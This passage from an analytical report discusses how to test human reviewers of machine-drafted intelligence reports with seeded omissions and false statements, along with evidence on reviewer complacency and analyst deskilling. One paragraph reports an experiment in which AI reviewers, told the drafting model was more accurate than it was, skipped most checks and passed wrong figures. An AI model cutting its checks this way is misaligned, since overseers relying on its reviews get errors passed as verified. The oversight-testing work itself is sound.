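An office's existing records can't replace such a test. A sign-off shows who approved a draft and when, but not how many of the sources the reviewer opened.

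Time spent is a poor guide too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same machine-written brief on three companies. Writing it by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst checks it against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. On a time sheet, the second analyst looks more productive. Rewarding longer reviews wouldn't solve this, since a reviewer can spend 34 minutes polishing the prose.

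Counting edits has the same weakness. A reviewer can rewrite half the sentences in the Sarel draft and still leave out the fuel clerk's call. Similarly, some doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients without fixing the error.

An office can't rely on complaints either. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a patient whose cancer a radiologist missed may never return to the clinic, so nobody there learns of the mistake. Readers of the Sarel paragraph are even less likely to report the omission, because they don't know the fuel clerk exists.

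A tester can measure reviewers by removing a known fact from each of many drafts and counting how often they notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, argues that statistical methods don't apply to reviewing a generated document because it isn't a sample from a fixed collection. That is a fair point about any single draft, but this test measures how reviewers perform across many drafts.

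### Running a seeded test

A small team that doesn't review drafts itself should run the test. For example, it could take 60 drafts, remove information from 20, add a false statement to another 20 and leave the rest unchanged.

1. Choose real, current machine drafts and collect every raw report the model received. Old drafts are a poor substitute, because an editor will recognize last month's news. Two analysts who know the subject read all the reports and correct each draft, so that the testers know what is in it. This is the expensive step. With forty reports per draft at two minutes each, it takes each analyst 80 hours.
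2. Define an omission before the test starts. *One note in three* cites audits in which omissions made up anywhere from 54 to 86 percent of AI note-takers' errors, and nobody can say how much of that range came from the reviewers' differing standards. An agency might count only facts that would change a main conclusion or how sure a reader should be of it.
3. Pick drafts at random and add one fault to each. To seed an omission, delete the fact from the draft but leave it in the raw reports. In a good Sarel draft, the tester would cut the fuel clerk's call and change the conclusion from "the reason is not yet clear" to "likely routine". False statements should include overstated claims as well as wrong digits.
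4. Have someone else read the altered passages for awkward joins. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people rated 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers, and judged that 34 percent did not fit with the sentences around them. Reviewers could catch a fault like that without opening a source.
5. Put the drafts in the normal queue with the normal deadline. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not when, or which drafts are involved.
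6. Score omissions and false statements separately. A reviewer catches an omission only by restoring the missing fact or naming it. Sending the draft back with "needs more detail" doesn't count.
7. Count false alarms, meaning objections to the 20 unaltered drafts that turn out to be wrong. If an objection is right, the testers missed a real fault and the reviewer deserves the credit.
8. Make sure no seeded draft gets out. The release software should block these drafts whatever the reviewer clicks. As soon as the reviewer decides, the testers reveal the fault, substitute the corrected version and delete every other copy, including those in email and shared folders. An office that can't guarantee this should run the test on a separate system, even though reviewers will then know it's a test.

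The testers can also send the editor the drafts that an analyst approved. That would show what share of the analyst's misses the editor catches, which was an assumption in the two-reader arithmetic.

A test of review should count false alarms as well as caught errors, even though judging objections takes time. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything would have scored very well.

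### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as watching a radar screen, separates how well people can tell good cases from bad ones from how readily they object. It starts from two rates:

*hit rate (H) = seeded drafts in which reviewers find the fault ÷ all seeded drafts*

*false alarm rate (F) = unaltered drafts in which reviewers report a fault that isn't there ÷ all unaltered drafts*

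Two further measures follow from these:

*sensitivity (d′) = z(H) − z(F)*

*threshold (c) = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. A sensitivity of zero means reviewers object to good drafts as often as to bad ones. A high threshold means they need strong evidence of a problem before they object.

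Suppose three teams each review 20 drafts with a seeded omission and 20 unaltered ones.

| Team | Omissions found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| B | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| C | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Team B finds many more omissions than team A, mainly because it objects more often, but it is hardly any better at telling complete drafts from incomplete ones. A manager could probably get team A to perform like team B by making it easier to object. To perform like team C, either team would need better information, such as the titles of the uncited reports.

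The formulas assume that a reviewer's impressions of good and bad drafts follow bell curves of equal width, which nobody has checked for this kind of work. They also treat finding a particular missing fact as a yes-or-no judgment. The results are therefore more useful for comparing teams on the same test than as absolute scores.

### Eight omissions out of twenty

Team A's catch rate for omissions is 40 percent, but 20 omissions is a small sample. Wilson's method gives a range for the true rate, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of seeded omissions:

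*95% interval = [p + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + 1.96²/n)*

If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted omissions, the interval for their catch rate runs from about 22 to 61 percent. The manager can conclude that these reviewers miss at least about four in ten omissions of the kind the testers planted. If a director has told Congress that human review ensures complete reporting, this result is enough to contradict the claim.

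A test with 20 seeded omissions is too small to show whether a new procedure helped. If a team catches 8 of 20 before training and 12 of 20 after, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from 10 percentage points worse to 46 points better. A larger test also gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate itself. The interval is 22 to 61 percent for 8 catches out of 20, but 33 to 47 percent for 80 out of 200.

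The formula treats all 20 results as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the calculated figure. If five reviewers each saw four seeded drafts, one careless reviewer could account for four of the misses. Four drafts each are also too few to rank individual reviewers.

A catch rate also doesn't show how many omissions reach readers, because that depends on how many the drafts contained. If one draft in ten has a serious omission, a 40 percent catch rate leaves serious omissions in six of every 100 finished reports. The low end of the interval would leave them in about eight, and the high end in about four.

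### Rare faults

A test in which two-thirds of the drafts have a serious fault will probably overstate how well reviewers catch faults, because people find things more easily when they are common. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched artificial luggage images for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

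Later work found the same thing outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that real airport officers were also better at finding guns, knives and bombs in test images when these were more common, and that the improvement lasted into a later set in which threats were rare again.

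When targets are rare, people seem to miss them mainly because they need more evidence before they report one. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms, which suggests this higher threshold. People also stop searching sooner. A reviewer whose last fifty drafts were fine may do the same with the fifty-first.

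Some of the laboratory effect may not carry over. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people in these tasks sometimes press the "nothing here" button too quickly out of habit, which is less of a danger when approval takes several minutes. No experiment seems to have tested rare omissions in written drafts. Still, the effect has appeared in trained radiologists and airport officers, so an agency should expect something similar until it has evidence otherwise.

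Mixing only a few seeded drafts into ordinary work makes the test more realistic but very slow. An office that handles 50 drafts a week and seeds an omission in one of them needs 20 weeks to reach 20 omissions. A reasonable compromise is to compare procedures in an occasional concentrated test, and to seed a few drafts throughout the year to see how far everyday performance falls below the test results.

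The trickle may itself improve performance, though only for the faults it contains. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only a tenth of the displays. Students found more Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and showed them where it was after they answered. The researchers then had people look for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained one letter, people got no better at finding the other.

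Eye tracking suggested why. People first looked at shapes similar to the letter that appeared most often in the extra displays. An office that seeds only wrong numbers could therefore train its reviewers to look for wrong numbers. Its catch rate would rise every quarter while its reports still left out the fuel clerk.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have run a version of this test for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the American system as it was being introduced. The system could also project an entire fictional bag, and it recorded each screener's responses, which the Federal Aviation Administration collected every three months.

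The system solves several problems that an intelligence agency would face. Screeners know that fake threats will appear, but not when. They learn at once when they have found one, so nobody searches a bag for it. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. In Britain, the company that manages the collection of fake threats also reviews the finished images for quality and consistency on the government's behalf, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. An agency could likewise have outsiders inspect its seeded drafts, so that managers can't improve their office's score by making the faults easy to find.

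It takes about 100 fake threats to score one airport screener reliably, and they have to be hard to spot. A screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, but an editor who gets one seeded draft a week would need about two years to review 100.

The largest difference is that the airport software always adds something to the picture, which is like adding a false statement to a report. Airport screening offers no precedent for testing whether reviewers notice that something has been left out.

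### Better drafts and less effort

Reviewers may also change how hard they work as the drafting tool improves, so last year's catch rate may not apply to this year's model. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken a mathematics test, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, while others got recommendations from an AI and were told how accurate it was.

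| Help the recruiter had | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often than those with the worse one and spent about 11 seconds less on each application, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, but on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored higher, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

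Dell'Acqua's tables show that recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with none, but retellings often overstate the experiment's result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), for example, quotes a popular book that says the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions. They also spent about as long on each application as recruiters working alone, so it may be more accurate to say that the worse AI made people try harder. The better AI would have got 85 percent right without any recruiter, so many of the recruiters' corrections made things worse.

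Checking less as drafts improve can be perfectly sensible. Lijo calculates how long a reviewer should check if they want to minimize everyone's time, including the time someone later spends dealing with missed errors. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed one costs 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong, and above that level:

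*minutes of checking = 5 × ln(share of drafts that are wrong ÷ 0.85%)*

If 20 percent of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 16 minutes. If 2 percent do, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on each. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. Over this range, a more accurate model saves review time but doesn't make the finished reports more accurate.

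This assumes a reviewer who knows the true error rate. One who thinks 0.2 percent of drafts are wrong when the real figure is 2 percent won't check at all, and every error will get through. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, though their results are weak evidence of how people behave. When told the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it did, the AI reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none.

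An agency should therefore measure its drafting tool's error rate, tell reviewers the rate, and repeat the seeded test after every major upgrade. It should also be slow to declare that a tool no longer needs checking. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one draft in 100 has a serious fault, auditors would have to check about 300 drafts against the full set of sources and find no serious faults.

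However, finished reports can improve even when the catch rate falls. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of drafts with a serious omission from 10 to 5 percent, and reviewers relax, so their catch rate drops from 40 to 20 percent. The share of finished reports with a serious omission still falls from 6 to 4 percent.

### Machine drafts against human products

Leaders care most about whether a human-reviewed machine draft is better or worse than a product people wrote themselves. A comparison trial can measure this, unlike a seeded test.

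For each question in the trial, the agency gives two analysts the same raw reports and deadline, and randomly assigns one to review a machine draft and the other to write the product unaided. Both versions then go through the usual editing. Auditors who haven't seen either version read the raw reports and list the facts that matter. They then count the omissions and false statements in each version without knowing how it was produced. Lijo calls the faults that remain after editing "escaped defects" and recommends this kind of blind audit for both ways of working.

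A separate group of readers, ideally people who use such reports at work, should rate how clear and useful each version is. The agency would have to remove any AI notice and put both versions in the same template. Readers may still recognize machine prose, so the testers should ask them to guess which version began as a machine draft. If they are right much more than half the time, the test wasn't blind.

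The trial can show what the reviewers contributed only if it also includes the unreviewed machine draft. Their contribution may be negative, since in Dell'Acqua's experiment people made the better AI's results worse.

If the reviewed machine drafts turn out to be quicker but less accurate, the agency has to decide whether the saving is worth it. Lijo suggests working out the cost at which the two balance:

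*break-even cost of a fault = minutes saved per product ÷ extra faults per product*

If machine drafting saves 18 minutes per product but lets through three extra faults per 100 products, it saves time overall only when a fault takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

The hospital and Google studies come fairly close to this design. Both compared AI and human summaries without telling the judges which was which, but neither followed an intelligence product from raw reports to reader. If 20 percent of human products and 10 percent of reviewed machine drafts had a serious omission, an agency running such a trial would need about 200 products of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Counting every fault, rather than recording only whether a product had one, would reduce that number somewhat.

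No intelligence agency seems to have published such a comparison, although one may have run it in secret. A Government Executive (2026) article on the CIA's first AI-generated report included no figures on the report's quality. The main extra work would be having analysts write a second version of each product, because the people who already evaluate finished products under ICD 203 could audit both versions.

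## Keeping analysts able to triage raw reporting

Anyone who audits finished products against their sources has to read a large batch of raw reports and decide which facts matter. A reviewer looking for an omission has to do the same, usually in a hurry. Analysts have mostly learned this skill by sorting through incoming reports every day, and software is taking over some of that work. According to the Aspen Institute (2024), the CIA was already using AI to triage, translate and transcribe content.

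No published study seems to have measured how well analysts triage before and after their agency adopts AI tools. The nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors, pilots, programmers and students. It gives more reason to worry about people who never learn to triage than about experienced analysts who stop doing it.

### What triage takes

Triage skill is mostly knowledge of one particular stream of reporting, including each source's record. An analyst who has followed Sarel for years might remember that the fuel clerk complains constantly, but that ships sailed within a week the last two times the clerk mentioned loading. The same analyst might remember that the dock foreman repeats gossip and got last year's exercise wrong. A newcomer who doesn't know these records would see two low-ranking sources and find the foreman's opinion more sensible.

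The analyst also knows what normal traffic looks like. For example, two supply ships at Berth 4 are unusual except in the month of the yearly exercise.

The hardest part is noticing what hasn't arrived. Suppose Sarel's navy usually warns fishing boats to stay clear a week before its exercise, and this year nobody has reported a warning. A tool that only ranks the reports in the queue can't rank a report that isn't there. An analyst who knows the pattern can still learn a lot from its absence:

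*new odds of an exercise = old odds × chance of no warning if there is an exercise ÷ chance of no warning if there isn't*

If the analyst starts out 70 percent sure that the exercise is going ahead, the odds are 7 to 3. Reports of a warning precede nine in ten exercises but appear in only one of every 20 weeks without an exercise. With no warning reported, the odds fall to 7/3 × 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.25, which is a probability of about 20 percent. The analyst now has a reason to look for another explanation of the ships and can find the fuel clerk's call. A reviewer who doesn't know that warnings usually precede exercises would read "likely routine" and have no reason to search.

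In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts about how they made decisions during an analysis task. They argue that designers of AI systems should understand how analysts gain expertise so that the systems don't hinder it. Although the six interviews can describe expertise, they can't show whether using a tool erodes it.

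### Experienced people who stop practicing

An analyst who triaged by hand for fifteen years can get out of practice, but one hired last year to review machine drafts never learned the skill. An agency that doesn't distinguish between them may offer a refresher course to new analysts who need initial training.

The best-known evidence of skill loss among AI users comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how they compared exams done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can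 turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 exams before and 22.4 percent of 648 exams after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

That would be a serious loss over a few months, but the study was not randomized, so the two sets of patients may have differed. For instance, doctors may have turned the AI on for the patients who seemed most likely to have growths. The season or some other trend could also have contributed, and the review calls the result an early signal.

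A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted exams in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

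| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end, five more often, and two about as often as before.

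The timing of the measurements may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other exams when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used the AI, a habit that could carry over to exams without it.

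The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than its 5,013 exams suggest. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 exams or fewer in the last phase. Everyone went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary improvement with time could have hidden some loss.

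Both groups of doctors also kept doing the whole exam themselves, while a machine flagged things for them to look at. An analyst who starts from a machine draft may stop going through the queue of raw reports altogether, which is a bigger change.

A study of airline pilots hints at which triage skills analysts would lose first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position and noticing that an instrument had failed. The researchers hadn't tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they couldn't measure a decline directly. If analysts are similar, they will keep skimming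 titles quickly for years but lose the habit of asking why something expected is missing, such as a warning to fishing boats.

Some of an analyst's loss would come from knowledge going out of date rather than from forgetting. Sources come and go, and navies change their routines. An analyst who returns to the queue after two years would know nothing about the new fuel clerk, however well they remembered the old one.

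### People who start with the machine

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers have run randomized experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

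The group with AI learned less, averaging about 50 percent on the quiz compared with about 65 percent for the other group. (The text of a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67 percent, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 fits 65 better.) People without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

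The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the part of programming most like reviewing a draft. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out what had gone wrong.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
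|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

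These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have already been better programmers or more curious. People who typed the AI's code in by hand scored no better than people who pasted it. A junior analyst who rewords a machine draft sentence by sentence may likewise appear to be working hard while learning very little about Sarel.

The experiment lasted about an hour and was immediately followed by a quiz, so it can't show what happens to someone who uses an assistant for two years on a job they care about. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and people had to question it through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that do whole tasks unprompted to leave people with even less to learn from.

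Reading summaries seems to have a similar effect. In experiments Melumad and Yun published in 2025, people who learned about a topic from an AI summary came away with shallower knowledge and wrote thinner advice than people who used ordinary web links, even when the underlying facts were the same. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on students' use of language models, cites another experiment in which people researching with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than people using a search engine did, but engaged with the topic less deeply. In a third, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged in their studies but then did worse on a test than students who had used traditional methods. A junior analyst's own impression is therefore poor evidence of how much they are learning.

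None of this shows that whole professions are losing expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' data on AI use cover millions of people but mainly record them using skills they already have. An agency's records have the same limitation. The agency can use them to count the products a new analyst approved, but not to find out what the analyst would have picked out of the queue alone.

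### The mentor's question

Intelligence analysts do much of their learning in conversation. A junior analyst brings a draft to a senior one, who asks why it leaves out a report from a fuel clerk. A June 2026 article in the CIA's journal argues that AI co-authorship could hold back junior analysts by reducing these exchanges, which teach them to understand problems and develop sound judgment. The junior analyst learns from the question by having to defend the choice to leave the report out. If a model made that choice, the junior analyst can only say that they never saw the report, and there isn't much to discuss.

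Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar argument about military commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that a commander's intuition develops through practice, needs experience to sustain it, and erodes when the commander defers to machines. Both articles describe a plausible mechanism that is consistent with the programming experiment, but neither measures anyone's skill.

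If analysts who start with machine drafts learn triage less well, the damage will be slow and hard to see. Suppose an office has 100 analysts who all learned to triage by hand. Each year a tenth of the staff leaves, and the replacements start with machine drafts. After five years, 59 of the original analysts are left, and after ten, 35. Average scores on triage tests would fall slightly each year, and a manager could blame any one year's drop on a hard test. Separate scores for analysts hired before and after the tool arrived would show the difference much sooner.

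AI could also teach triage. Analysts usually wait months to learn whether they picked the right reports, and often never find out. A junior analyst could get feedback from a model the same afternoon. The Norwegian trial gives a mild reason for caution. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI than before, but after it was removed they showed no significant gain once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. However, that tool only pointed out polyps and wasn't designed to teach.

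### Whether the skill can safely lapse

Perhaps triage will become another skill that people can lose without much harm, like mental arithmetic. Few adults can multiply 17 by 24 in their heads, and it rarely matters, because calculators are almost never wrong and anyone can see that an answer of 4,080 is too large.

Software should do some of the triage, such as removing duplicates, sorting reports by subject and finding every mention of Berth 4. A supervisor can check that work with a sample. Software could probably also keep a better record than any analyst of how often the fuel clerk has been right. It could even flag that the warning to fishing boats is missing, if someone told it to expect one or it learned the pattern from past years. A current model may already choose reports better than a typical analyst does, though no agency has published a comparison.

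Omissions are often harder to notice than arithmetic errors, because a draft that leaves out important reporting can still look complete. To learn whether a triage tool is good enough to use without supervision, an agency has to compare the tool's choices with those of people who can read the same reports and judge what matters. If the agency keeps no one with that skill, it can no longer tell whether losing the skill was safe, or whether the next version of the tool is worse.

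That is an argument for keeping some analysts skilled, but not necessarily all of them. An office might manage with a few skilled analysts on each major subject, provided they are the ones who audit the drafts.

Martin's account of intelligence as delegation helps explain why somebody at the agency has to keep the ability to triage raw reporting. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, and so depends on the agency to notice when an analyst has misread them. If the agency has a model read the reporting and keeps nobody who can judge the result, nobody between the intercept and the president can notice a misreading.

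The opposite worry is that agencies will protect old skills for so long that the agencies themselves are no longer needed. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that agencies may become obsolete before they know it unless they change, and proposes a new way of thinking about the craft of intelligence, with investments and policy changes to match. Agencies already have private competitors. Schlickenmaier had argued in *Transforming Intelligence Production Through Lean Start-up Methods* (2023) that private firms can now collect signals from space for commercial clients and that private analysts have their own tools.

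This is a good argument against making analysts read everything by hand, since a night's reports can take most of a working day to read and a customer who needs an answer by noon will go elsewhere. It is a weaker argument for giving up triage skill altogether. A private firm can buy the same models and much of the same commercial data, but it can't easily get the knowledge, built over ten years, of which of an agency's secret sources exaggerate. Martin counts competitive advantage among the purposes of intelligence, and that knowledge is part of an agency's advantage.

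### Four remedies and their costs

The hours below are based on 46 working weeks a year, ten seconds to read a title, two minutes to read a report, and three hours to draft a product. The value of each remedy is mostly guesswork, because nobody seems to have tested any of them on analysts.

| Remedy | Hours a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided triage once a week | 56 per analyst | May be too occasional to keep the skill up |
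| Juniors draft one product a week before seeing the machine's | 161 per junior, 23 per mentor | Slower output in the first year |
| A month on another desk | About 160 per analyst | Knowledge of the first desk's sources goes stale |
| Two unaided tests a year | 2.4 per analyst, 27 to prepare | Reveals a gap without closing it |

**Unaided triage.** Once a week, the analyst goes through 200 titles without the tool's ranking and opens the 20 most promising reports. This takes 73 minutes, about 3 percent of a 40-hour week. Some of that time isn't extra work, since the analyst's selection can double as the independent second triage that helps to find omissions in a colleague's draft. However, the doctors in the Polish study kept doing some exams without AI, and their detection rate in those exams fell. If the fall was real, mixing a little unaided work with a lot of aided work didn't prevent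 it. A full week without the tool every couple of months might do more good than a weekly session, and an agency could try both.

In **drafting first**, a junior analyst picks the reports and writes the product, then compares it with the machine draft and spends half an hour discussing the differences with a mentor. This method has the best research support because juniors make their own errors and work out what went wrong. The mentor can also ask about the junior's own choice of reports. The junior could still ask a model what a naval supply ship carries or how fuel orders work, since the programmers who asked only about concepts did fairly well, but shouldn't ask it which reports matter. The method takes about four weeks of a new analyst's year, and managers will be tempted to drop it the first time the office is busy.

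Records of how experienced analysts made their choices could make those half hours more useful. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that finished documents leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed, and proposes using AI to record these in a searchable log. A junior analyst could then read why someone once took the fuel clerk seriously, though they would probably learn less from that than from making such a decision themselves.

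Rotating analysts between desks spreads experience and may bring a new perspective to a stale account. But it could easily weaken triage, because so much of the skill is knowledge of particular sources, and an analyst who moves from Sarel to another country starts again as a newcomer. It would be safer to keep analysts on the same country and rotate the triage task, so that each member of the Sarel team takes a month-long turn reading the raw queue.

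To test triage, two experts read all 200 reports from a past day and agree on the few that mattered most. Analysts who haven't seen that day's queue get the titles and have 73 minutes to open whichever reports they like and submit their own selection. Their score is the share of the experts' list that they picked. This measures how well analysts select reports themselves, so it complements a seeded test, which measures what the same analysts catch in a draft.

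*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025, suggests why the test should exclude AI. Someone who has learned from AI and someone who has only handed it the task can produce the same work with it. Stronger signs of an AI-assisted style of practice went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users linked to elite competitions. The researchers think qualifying for those competitions screens out people who have substituted AI for practice. These are correlations among unusually keen programmers, but an office that looks only at AI-assisted products would have the same trouble telling which analysts had learned from AI.

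Telling people not to use AI doesn't reliably stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about 25 percent still did. They got a clean comparison only after switching to a platform that let them record screens. An agency controls its own classified computers, so it can turn the tool off when analysts are supposed to work without it.

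Timing matters more for the test than for the other remedies, because an agency that first tests its analysts after three years of using the tool will have no earlier scores to compare with the new ones. The CIA's April 2026 plan set a two-year timetable for putting AI coworkers into analysts' software, so many of its analysts could still take the test before the new tools reach them.
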